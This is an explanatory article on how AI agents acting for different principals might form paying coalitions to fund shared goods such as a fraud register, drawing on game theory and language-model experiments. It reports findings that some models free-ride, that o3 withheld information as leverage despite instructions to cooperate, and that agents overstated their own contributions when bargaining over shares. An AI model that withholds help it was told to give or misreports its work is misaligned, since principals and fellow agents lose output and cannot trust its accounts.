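# How AI agents could form coalitions that pay their members and produce public goods

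## AI agents, shared goods and the free-rider problem

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, on behalf of a person or organisation, which economists call the agent's principal. When many agents trade in the same markets for different principals, some things would help all of them, such as a list of dishonest sellers or a common format for refunds. Each agent would benefit even if only the others paid, so each has a reason not to pay. Agents could get around this free-rider problem by forming a coalition, a group that agrees to act jointly and divide the costs and gains. Researchers can study whether agents would form one, and what would hold it together, using game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and now also experiments with language models.

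Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. A chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent can read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). OpenAI's Dots, which run inside ChatGPT, browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user lets them access. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). The company's examples of their use include looking for a better internet deal after a bill goes up (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Meta launched a rival, Muse, in the United States in September. Muse books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card, and a separate system makes it stop and ask before it does anything consequential (Constantin, *Meta launches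 Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026).

That stop matters because an agent that must ask before each payment cannot commit its principal's money by itself. Most of the consumer products keep the stop. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes ChatGPT's Wallet feature, which completes purchases with the user's approval. *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (Radar Digital) describes a pilot that Visa runs with two invoicing companies, in which the agents pay only invoices that the buyer has approved. The caution suits the customers, since most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

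Large companies have gone further. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reported that Walmart's AI settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert still approves the final agreement. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as using AI to negotiate binding terms at scale.

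Deals between AI agents are harder to find outside the laboratory. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Commercial payment systems for agents are starting to appear. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) launched a service through which agents can pay one another as little as fractions of a cent, though its announcement describes the design and lists partners without giving usage figures. How agents should treat the other side is also unsettled. Loupia reported in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026) that Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents to negotiate for people.

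### Public goods and the register of fraudulent sellers

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Street lighting is the usual example, because a passer-by doesn't use it up and the town can't light the street only for people who paid their taxes. One candidate in the agent economy is an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, which Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are drafting, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). If the standard stays open, a business that didn't help draft it can adopt it and leave no less for the rest. Free riding means enjoying a shared good without paying towards it, as a household does when it watches the neighbours' fireworks from its own garden.

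Suppose ten AI agents, each acting for a different principal, buy on the same online marketplaces, where some sellers take the money and send nothing. The agents could keep a shared register of these sellers. An agent contributes by checking a batch of complaints and publishing the names, which costs it 6 credits. The new entries save each of the ten agents, including the contributor, 2 credits in losses. Anyone can read the register, and one reader's use of it leaves no less for others.

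Each contribution therefore costs 6 credits and produces 20, but only 2 of the 20 return to the agent that paid. If *k* of the other nine agents contribute, an agent that doesn't contribute nets 2*k* credits, while one that does nets 2(*k* + 1) − 6, or 2*k* − 4.

| Contributors among the other nine | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from not contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
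| 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 |

Each agent nets 14 credits if all ten contribute and 0 if none do. If only one free-rides, it nets 18 and the other nine net 12 each.

In every row, the agent ends up with 4 more credits if it keeps its money. This difference is the cost of contributing minus the 2 credits the agent gets back from its own contribution, so it is the same however many others pay. Not contributing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do.

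A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If all ten agents keep their money, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that started contributing alone would go from 0 to −4. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, since any agent could go from 14 to 18 by stopping. Yet moving from no contributions to ten would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, because every agent would gain 14. No agent can make that change alone. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if all cooperated.

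The figures are invented, and only their order matters. If a contribution costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* agents, the dilemma exists whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, which here means 2 < 6 < 20. An agent that traded so heavily that its own contribution saved it 7 credits would pay without any coalition, and the other nine would benefit without paying. Contributors can also profit when some agents don't take part. If only four pay, they net 2 credits each, while the six who don't pay net 8 each.

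The result also depends on assumptions that people could change: the agents choose once and face no later consequences, nobody pays or punishes anyone for the choice, and each agent counts only its own principal's credits. Real agents need not count only their own principal's credits, although recent language models often free ride when nothing discourages it.

### Cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the field that studies such problems among AI systems. Computer scientists had worked on bargaining and coalitions among software agents for decades before *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, set an agenda for the field. The paper groups the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, now funds this work. Its *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*,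 which covers the grant area closest to the register, requires methods to work on self-interested agents. It excludes projects in which the agents share rewards or somebody must control how every agent is designed.

The condition is reasonable, since ten agents with ten principals may come from several competing developers. For some kinds of method, the Cooperative AI Foundation also prefers that universal adoption produce high total welfare, that it be an equilibrium, and that the method hold up when some agents do not adopt it. The rule "always contribute" meets only the first of these preferences. Ten agents that follow it net 140 credits between them, the best possible total, but any one of them gains by dropping the rule, and an agent that follows it alone loses 4 credits. So building good intentions into some of the agents would not be enough, and the incentives have to change. The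 foundation also warns that techniques by which agents shape one another's incentives could do society net harm, which is a fair worry because sellers' agents could use them to keep prices high.

### An economy of agents

How much this matters depends on how much agents come to trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin, meaning whether they are designed on purpose or emerge as people adopt agents, and by permeability, meaning how much events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. On the present course, they expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy. The products of 2026 fit this forecast so far, since Muse pays with its user's ordinary card. They warn of contagion, citing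 the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They add that no single actor controls permeability, so changing it requires solving a collective action problem first. The register poses the same dilemma on a smaller scale.

One of their scenarios has two personal assistants trying to book the same accommodation for the same date. The assistant whose user minds less gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The assistant that was paid can spend the money on requests its user cares about more, so both users gain. Payment works here because only one party can have the room, so the party that wants it has to pay. But being able to pay each other cheaply isn't enough for agents to provide a shared good like the register. Its readers get their 2 credits per contribution whether they pay or not, so an agent that tried to sell them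 an open register would have nothing to withhold. Payments can still help if they depend on who contributes, and for that the agents need an agreement.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey the same prospect as economists and are warier of applying standard economic models to AI agents. Some experiments find that language models choose as textbook agents would, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, but others cast doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. In tests of strategic economic reasoning that Hadfield and Koh cite, the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing. That score is now out of date, but their deeper objection holds up better. A designer cannot write down everything a principal wants, just as the parties to a contract cannot provide for every circumstance, so nobody can be sure what an agent is optimising.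 The payoff table above counts credits to the principal, but an agent might be weighing something else.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a problem that would arise even if agents served their principals perfectly. A negotiator who is less anxious for a deal tends to get better terms, an idea they trace to the economist Thomas Schelling. A principal has limited control over a human negotiator's temperament but can, in theory, choose an AI agent's preferences. If every principal chooses a stubborn agent, the deals fail and nobody gets the gains from them. Ten principals who each told their agent to hold out for a discount on the 6 credits could easily end up with no register, and each would get 0 instead of the 14 they turned down.

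### What a paying coalition needs

The register can exist only if agents join the coalition, and they are free to refuse. Their incentive to refuse does not shrink as the coalition succeeds. An agent nets 14 as a member of a full coalition, but 18 if it stays out while the other nine pay.

Agents that join need a way to share the costs. Equal shares work if all ten agents are identical. But suppose one buys so rarely that each contribution saves it only half a credit. A full register is then worth 5 credits to it and an equal share of the cost is 6, so it would be 1 credit worse off than with no register. The other nine would still net 14 credits each, so they could cover part of its share at little loss to themselves.

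But a discount for agents that trade seldom gives heavy traders a reason to pose as light ones. The members therefore need honest bargaining, or at least rules that make false claims unprofitable. Even truthful agents may not bargain as equals. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants win better deals for their users, so the cost shares could depend on the quality of the agent rather than the benefit to its principal.

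The coalition also has to ensure that agents pay their agreed shares. If the others' actions stay the same, an agent that promises its 6 credits but doesn't pay them is 4 credits better off, so enforcement has to penalise breaking the promise or reward keeping it by more than 4 credits. Existing payment systems provide only part of what this requires. Mastercard's service gives every agent a credential and enforces spending limits that an organisation sets. These limits guard against overspending, but the coalition needs a way to make agents pay what they promised.

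Somebody also has to verify what the money bought. An agent could skip the checking, submit made-up names and count that as its contribution. Honest sellers would lose business because of the false entries, and the buyers would save nothing. Members can reward or penalize only what they can observe, and telling a true fraud report from an invented one takes work. All ten agents would benefit from that work, but each would prefer that another agent paid for it.

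## How AI agents behave when nothing rewards cooperation

Suppose one of the ten agents never adds anything to the register. It may have selfishly calculated that it keeps 4 more credits by leaving the work to the others. It may have misunderstood the situation, for instance by treating the other buyers as rivals. Or it may have meant to contribute but not followed through, perhaps because it checked the complaints and never posted the names. The other nine agents see the same missing entries in each case, but the remedies differ. A large enough payment would give a calculating agent a reason to contribute, but would do little for an agent that loses track of its tasks.

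Researchers can partly separate these causes by removing the gain from free riding, or by automating some of the agent's work and seeing what still goes wrong.

### Reasoning and free riding

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of selfish calculation. It tested four pairs of models in a one-round public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each, and each either keeps them all or puts them all into a project, which doubles the points and splits them evenly among the four players. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so a player always earns more by keeping them, whatever the others do. Yet if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. One model in each pair answers directly, and the other is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows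 how many times each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Developer | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same, with extended thinking: 93 |

The models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. When they made GPT-4o write out 15 steps before choosing, it contributed in only 33% of trials. In one trial with five steps, its last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt set no goal. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contribution rate barely changed, so reasoning does not always lead to free riding.

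Li and Shirado then had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it, yet all-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. The group's overall contribution rate then fell below 50% because GPT-4o's rate fell faster than o1's rose.

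In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally, so in a full group of seven a contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to its giver. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average, and in 69% of cases it gave 5 or fewer. It explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 18.7 and never gave 5 or fewer. People averaged 18.3 in the earlier experiment that this one was modelled on.

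In each round the agents could join a group whose members could reward or fine one another, so the test did not fully remove incentives. o1-mini joined this group only 28% of the time. The reasoning models also differed from one another. At its medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini joined the group in every round, gave about 11 tokens and never free rode. At the high setting it gave 5 tokens or fewer in 30% of cases, but that figure comes from a single run.

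### Newer models

In models released since then, the link between reasoning and cooperation is less simple. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the register problem. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4% and Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2%. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

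Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate, a pattern that looks calculated. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. The larger models played each condition only once, against scripted opponents, so these rates are not fixed traits. Opus 4.6's average depends on which scripts it met, because it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated but only 4.5% after an opponent had defected.

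Some contributions are as hard to explain as the refusals. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) gave six players 40 units each and let each player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, or 20 per player, the players lose all the units they have kept with a probability they know in advance.

When that probability was zero, contributing helped nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 contributed between 18 and 37 units on average, which neither selfishness nor concern for the group explains. Ignorance does not fully explain it either, because at risks above zero, Luna, Haiku and Flash-Lite could mostly identify which strategy earned more, yet they contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was low or high. They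 seem to follow a habit of contributing a fair share.

Misunderstanding can also make an agent hurt itself. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) looked for such cases by measuring how often nine models, in groups of five, told lies that lowered both their own payoff and the group's. The average rate ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2, though none of these lies occurred in the public goods game.

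Qwen3-235B was the clearest case of a model failing to carry out a plan. In the game that Huynh and colleagues ran, its groups paid steadily for nine rounds, and then almost every member paid nothing in the tenth. They reached the target in 2% of games, although every group would have reached it if each member had repeated its ninth-round move. The model stopped paying as often when the group needed its payment as when it did not. Groups of five Flash-Lite agents succeeded in every game without a Qwen agent, but in only 11 of 30 games with one. A register coalition that needed every promised contribution to reach its target would also be vulnerable to a single member that stopped paying.

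### When helping costs nothing

In most of these games, an agent that contributes gives up some of its own payoff, so selfishness could explain every refusal. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents that lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company's information is split into 100 pieces, which start out scattered among the agents. Each agent always has two open tasks, each needing four pieces, and earns $10,000 for every task it submits. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. An agent asks a holder for a missing piece, and the holder can send a copy at no cost and keep the original.

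All ten agents are instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate to achieve this. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so even a purely selfish agent would have no reason to prefer keeping it. The instruction should therefore be enough to make the agents send pieces.

A group's score is the number of tasks it completes, as a percentage of the number a simple script completes under the same rules. The script asks every holder for every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The script averaged 204 because agents accumulate pieces that they need later. OpenAI's o3 scored 17%, or about 34 tasks, while the weaker o3-mini scored 50%. Across all eight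 models, general ability did not predict the score, although eight models is a small sample.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests and the agents decided whether to answer, so a low score suggests that they withheld answers. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggests that the agents failed to ask for what they needed or to submit finished work. All scores are percentages of the script's total.

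| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but poor at asking. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could do the work but withheld information from the others.

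About 39% of o3's private notes contained language about withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". o3's groups earned about a fifth of what Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Agents lost nothing by sending information, so even a selfish agent that understood the game would have had no reason to haggle over it. o3's behavior is therefore closer to misunderstanding the game than to selfish calculation.

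The diagnosis fits o3-mini less well. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests, yet only 0.1% of its notes showed deliberate withholding, and it still answered about three quarters of the requests. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it held every piece, down from 95% in the ordinary game. Unwillingness to share can't explain why an agent would not collect its own $10,000. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, which would be a failure to carry out the plan.

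Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **Precise instructions.** They told the agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit at once. GPT-5-mini doubled its output from 79 tasks to 157, DeepSeek-R1 went from 94 to 166, and o3 from 34 to 63.
- **A bonus for sharing.** An extra $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised o3 from 34 tasks to 100 and GPT-5-mini to 137.
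- **Less information.** Hiding the other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes raised o3-mini from 103 tasks to 133, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 132 to 112. Because all three things disappeared together, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

The bonus helped o3 most, as one would expect if indifference was part of its problem. GPT-5-mini fits the diagnosis less well, because it was said to lack the will to help but gained more from clear instructions than from the bonus. Members of a register coalition could therefore start by spelling out what each agent must do, which costs almost nothing. They would probably gain less from this, though, because agents gave up nothing by sending a piece of information, whereas they would give up something by contributing to the register. Larger coalitions might also do worse, since Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% of the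 script's total to 51% when the number of agents rose from ten to 20.

### People who know that others may use AI

Some contributors to shared goods will still be people making their own decisions, and the presence of AI may change what they do. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran an online experiment with 241 participants in groups of four. Each participant had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. Participants who could not use AI contributed an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody else could use it either, and 7.39 when they knew that others in the group might consult it. This 22% drop was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, in a one-sided test.

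Participants' estimates of how much the others would consider appropriate to contribute fell clearly, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. The contributions they expected from the others fell only slightly, and that drop could easily be chance. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. Effort fell as well in a second game, where the group's return depended on the member who made the least effort, although Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI advice would help people coordinate there.

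Whether the wariness was justified depends on the model. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. The game lasted one round, so the participants could not learn how the others behaved. Experience might undo some of the effect, because *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that behaviour rather than identity drives cooperation in groups that mix people and AI.

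### From laboratory games to deployed agents

The models in these experiments played for imaginary money, mostly against scripts or copies of themselves, and knew the exact payoffs. An agent on a real marketplace would have to estimate how much a fraud report saves its principal. It would also deal with agents built on other models, and the mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 show that results from identical copies do not always hold in mixed groups. Even when a group's overall behaviour matches that of humans, the match may be misleading. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a mismatch between group-level and individual behaviour when language models stand in for people in repeated social dilemmas.

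A deployed agent also has a goal, unlike the models tested by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of adding one. With neutral wording and no risk of loss, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18 units into the pool. When the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered, it paid 0.3. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's contribution fell from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's hardly changed. An agent told to save its principal money might stop cooperating just as readily. But with no risk of loss, those payments helped nobody, whereas a contribution to the register saves the other nine agents 18 credits in total, so an agent that stopped making useless payments could still be willing to contribute to the register.

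More capable agents should make fewer mistakes of understanding and execution, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) that competence does not remove the dilemma. A model's behaviour is also a weak guide to how its successor will behave. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. A principal that upgraded its agent could unintentionally turn a reliable contributor to the register into a free rider, and the other members would find out only when the entries stopped.

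## What a coalition is and how it divides its earnings

In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) define a coalition as a group of agents that make agreements with one another but deal with everyone else at arm's length. Their examples include cartels, customs unions and groups that provide public goods. They study how such groups form and assume that members then keep their agreements. The standard theory of how coalitions share money rests on the same assumption.

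A coalition differs from a team because its members act for different principals, any of whom can withdraw their agent. The agents that Yadav and colleagues tested were a team because they all worked for one company, which had no need to pay any of them to stay. Agents in a market also act for different principals, but they respond to prices and need no joint plan. In a one-off trade, two agents agree on a single exchange and owe each other nothing afterwards. The ten buying agents would be a coalition if they agreed who would check which complaints and how to split the cost, even if they still competed for the same bargains.

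### What each group can earn

Before joining a coalition, an agent needs to know what it could earn alone or in a different group. Game theorists describe these options with a characteristic function, which gives the total that every possible group could earn by working together without outsiders.

Suppose a marketplace pays for evidence against fraudulent sellers. Agent 1 holds payment records that show which orders never arrived. Agents 2 and 3 can each trace the accounts those sellers use, but only if they have the records. Writing *v* for the characteristic function:

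- Any agent alone earns nothing: *v*(1) = *v*(2) = *v*(3) = 0.
- Agent 1 with either tracer earns 60: *v*(1,2) = *v*(1,3) = 60.
- The two tracers without the records earn nothing: *v*(2,3) = 0.
- All three earn 90, because two tracers find more than one but some of their work overlaps: *v*(1,2,3) = 90.

These figures are based on the assumption that a group's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. It is reasonable for evidence sold to one customer, but not for an open register, which also benefits non-members.

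A division of the 90 credits is individually rational if every agent gets at least what it would earn alone. Here each agent would earn nothing alone, so this only rules out negative shares. Suppose agent 1 gets 20 and the tracers get 35 each. All three do better than they would alone, but agents 1 and 2 together receive 55 and could earn 60 by dropping agent 3.

A stricter test limits the divisions to the core, which contains those that share out everything the full group earns and that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. Agents 1 and 2 must together get at least 60, which leaves at most 30 for agent 3. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can get at most 30. So the core contains every division that gives each tracer between 0 and 30 credits and agent 1 the rest. An equal split of 30 each just qualifies, and so does giving all 90 to agent 1, so a division can be stable without being fair.

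### Paying agents for what they add

The Shapley value specifies a single way to divide a coalition's earnings. Each agent receives the average amount it would add to the group's earnings by joining, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
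| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Agent 1 gets 50 because neither tracer can earn anything without agent 1's records. The division is in the core because agent 1 and either tracer together receive 70, more than the 60 they could earn as a pair, and the two tracers together receive 40, though they could earn nothing without agent 1.

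With more agents, grouping the orders by who has already joined is easier. If *n* agents take part, the chance that a given set of *s* agents, and no others, arrives before agent *i* is *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!. Agent 2 has a 1/6 chance of finding only agent 1 there and a 1/3 chance of finding both others, so its value is 60/6 + 30/3 = 20, as in the table.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a coalition's earnings that meets four conditions: the shares add up to what the full group earns, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member gets the sum of its shares from the two games. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists these conditions in applying the Shapley value to groups of language models.

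None of the four conditions guarantees that members will stay. A classical theorem shows that the Shapley value is in the core if an agent never adds less to a group after the group grows. The tracers don't meet this condition, because agent 2 adds 60 to agent 1 alone but only 30 once agent 3 has joined. Eslami (2026) points out in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* that the theorem does not apply to agents with overlapping skills, which are common among language-model agents.

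If the second tracer added nothing, so that all three agents together earned 60, the Shapley value would give them 40, 10 and 10. Agent 1 and one tracer would then receive 50 together and could earn 60 by leaving. The only division in the core would give agent 1 everything, because it could always replace one tracer with the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with the same proportions and concludes that paying for average contributions rewards agents that the group could do without, while paying for bargaining power gives nothing to agents that can replace one another.

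### When no division is stable

Now suppose every pair can earn 80 and all three agents together can earn 90. Each pair must receive at least 80, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 240. Every agent belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts each share twice, and the shares must add up to at least 120. The group has only 90, so the core is empty.

The Shapley value still exists and, by symmetry, gives each agent 30. But agents 1 and 2 could leave and take 40 each. Agent 3 could then offer agent 1 a share of 50 and keep 30. Agent 2, left with nothing, could respond by offering agent 3 an even split of 80. Some pair can always gain by breaking the current arrangement, even though the full group earns the most. The outcome then depends on details that the characteristic function omits, such as who can make offers and whether agents can renegotiate.

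The calculations also assume that everyone knows the true figures. In the first example, suppose agent 2 convinced the others that agents 1 and 3 could earn only 30 without it, instead of 60. Its Shapley payment would rise from 20 to 30, and agents 1 and 3 would each lose 5. Any scheme for real agents therefore has to rely on their honesty or check what they report.

### Language models choosing partners

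Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, treat coalition formation as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. In their model, a group earns more if its members cover more skills, but its coordination cost rises faster than its size. Members split what is left equally, so they choose partners without bargaining over shares. A set of groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or be alone.

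Guo and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a stable set of groups exists and agents moving one at a time reach it in a limited number of rounds. One condition is that every move that benefits the mover also raises total earnings. Another is that agents judge payoffs with a small enough error margin, below about 0.04 in the game they tested. The models' margins were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the guarantee does not cover them.

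A second theorem drops the accuracy condition and gives a minimum probability of stability. That minimum depends heavily on consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked again. An agent can settle in the wrong group if it always prefers that group, but it can't settle if it keeps changing its mind. For six agents, two each built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, the minimum came to 35%. That figure includes a factor of 0.90 that Guo and colleagues estimated from their own trials. With the value their theory guarantees, 0.38, the minimum would be about 15%. The agents reached stability in 73.2% of 400 trials when a five-step prompt told them to compare skills and coordination costs, and in 41.8% when the researchers just asked which group they preferred.

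A bigger problem with the 73.2% is that the researchers counted groups as stable when the agents said they did not want to move. Under the paper's payoff formula and skill scores, each of the six agents would earn at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in any larger group, so an agent that maximised its payoff would always leave. The result shows that the agents often settled on groups, but not that staying was in their interest.

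Guo and colleagues assume that agents state their preferences truthfully. They argue informally that lying would usually put the liar in a worse group, but acknowledge that an agent might lie to influence which groups other agents end up in.

### Language models bargaining over shares

In *Shapley-Coop*, a 2025 paper by Hua, Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, agents negotiate payments to each other. In the simplest test, one agent must give up 1 point to pull a lever that lets a second agent go through a door and collect 10. Together they gain 9, and neither can succeed alone, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5. The agent at the door must pay the other 5.5 to cover the lost point and leave it with 4.5.

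Agents built on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed this test without negotiation and succeeded only sometimes with ordinary negotiation. Shapley-Coop adds prompts before and after the agents act. The earlier prompts make them consider whether their actions help or harm others, and the later ones make them consider what each agent contributed. With the full method, the agents cooperated and their payoffs came close to the Shapley division.

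A harder test has a free-rider problem like the register's. Four game characters fight a monster, and each gets 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for shielding or healing the others. At the easiest level, agents using ordinary negotiation blocked 300 points of damage across three runs, while agents using Shapley-Coop blocked 5,100. The Shapley-Coop agents' final shares of the reward were within one percentage point of the target at that level and within three at the harder levels.

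It is less clear that the target was right. Hua and colleagues give a formula for dividing rewards after a task. For each agent, it averages over every possible group, but the number it averages is always what the full group would lose without that agent, so the average equals that loss. In the example with the two tracers, the losses are 90, 30 and 30, which add up to 150, but the agents have only 90 to share.

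The third test used a simulated software company. For one small app, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, although the researchers' measure of their work put the officer's share between 5.0% and 11.7% and the programmer's between 30.9% and 47.1%. Agents argued hard for their own roles, and one programmer said, "Without me, no app exists". *Shapley-Coop* relies on a shared record of what each agent did and includes no penalty for exaggerating what that work was worth. Its evidence is experimental, and it does not prove that self-interested agents will agree on accurate shares.

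### Finding a coalition across organisations

In *Internet of Agentic AI*, Yang and Zhu (2026) propose a network in which organisations find partners for tasks they cannot do alone. A clinic, for instance, might need other institutions' agents to read a scan, suggest a diagnosis and check insurance cover. Their algorithm searches the clinic's immediate neighbours in the network, then widens the search until it finds a group that has the necessary skills and whose reward covers its costs. If several groups qualify, it picks the one that needs the least effort.

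Yang and Zhu give definitions and an algorithm but no theorem. In one simulated network of 40 organisations, the algorithm found a coalition of three with costs of 4.51 and a reward of 8.25. The simulation treats skills and costs as known, so no organisation can gain by overstating them.

They call a coalition incentive compatible if each member does at least as well inside it as outside. They do not test whether agents do best by telling the truth, which is the more common meaning of the term. They also assume there is only one task at a time and so set the value of every outside option to zero, which reduces the condition to individual rationality. The three agents with an empty core would meet it with 30 credits each, although any two of them could get 40 each by leaving together.

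### A market inside a team

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions to decide which agent acts next. At each step, the agents that judge themselves suited to the situation bid, and the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose three agents act in turn with bids of 10, 20 and 30, and the finished task earns 50. The first pays 10 to the system and receives 20 from the second, so it gains 10. The second pays 20 and receives 30, also gaining 10, and the third pays 30 and receives 50, gaining 20. The system removes agents that run out of money and creates variations of the rich ones.

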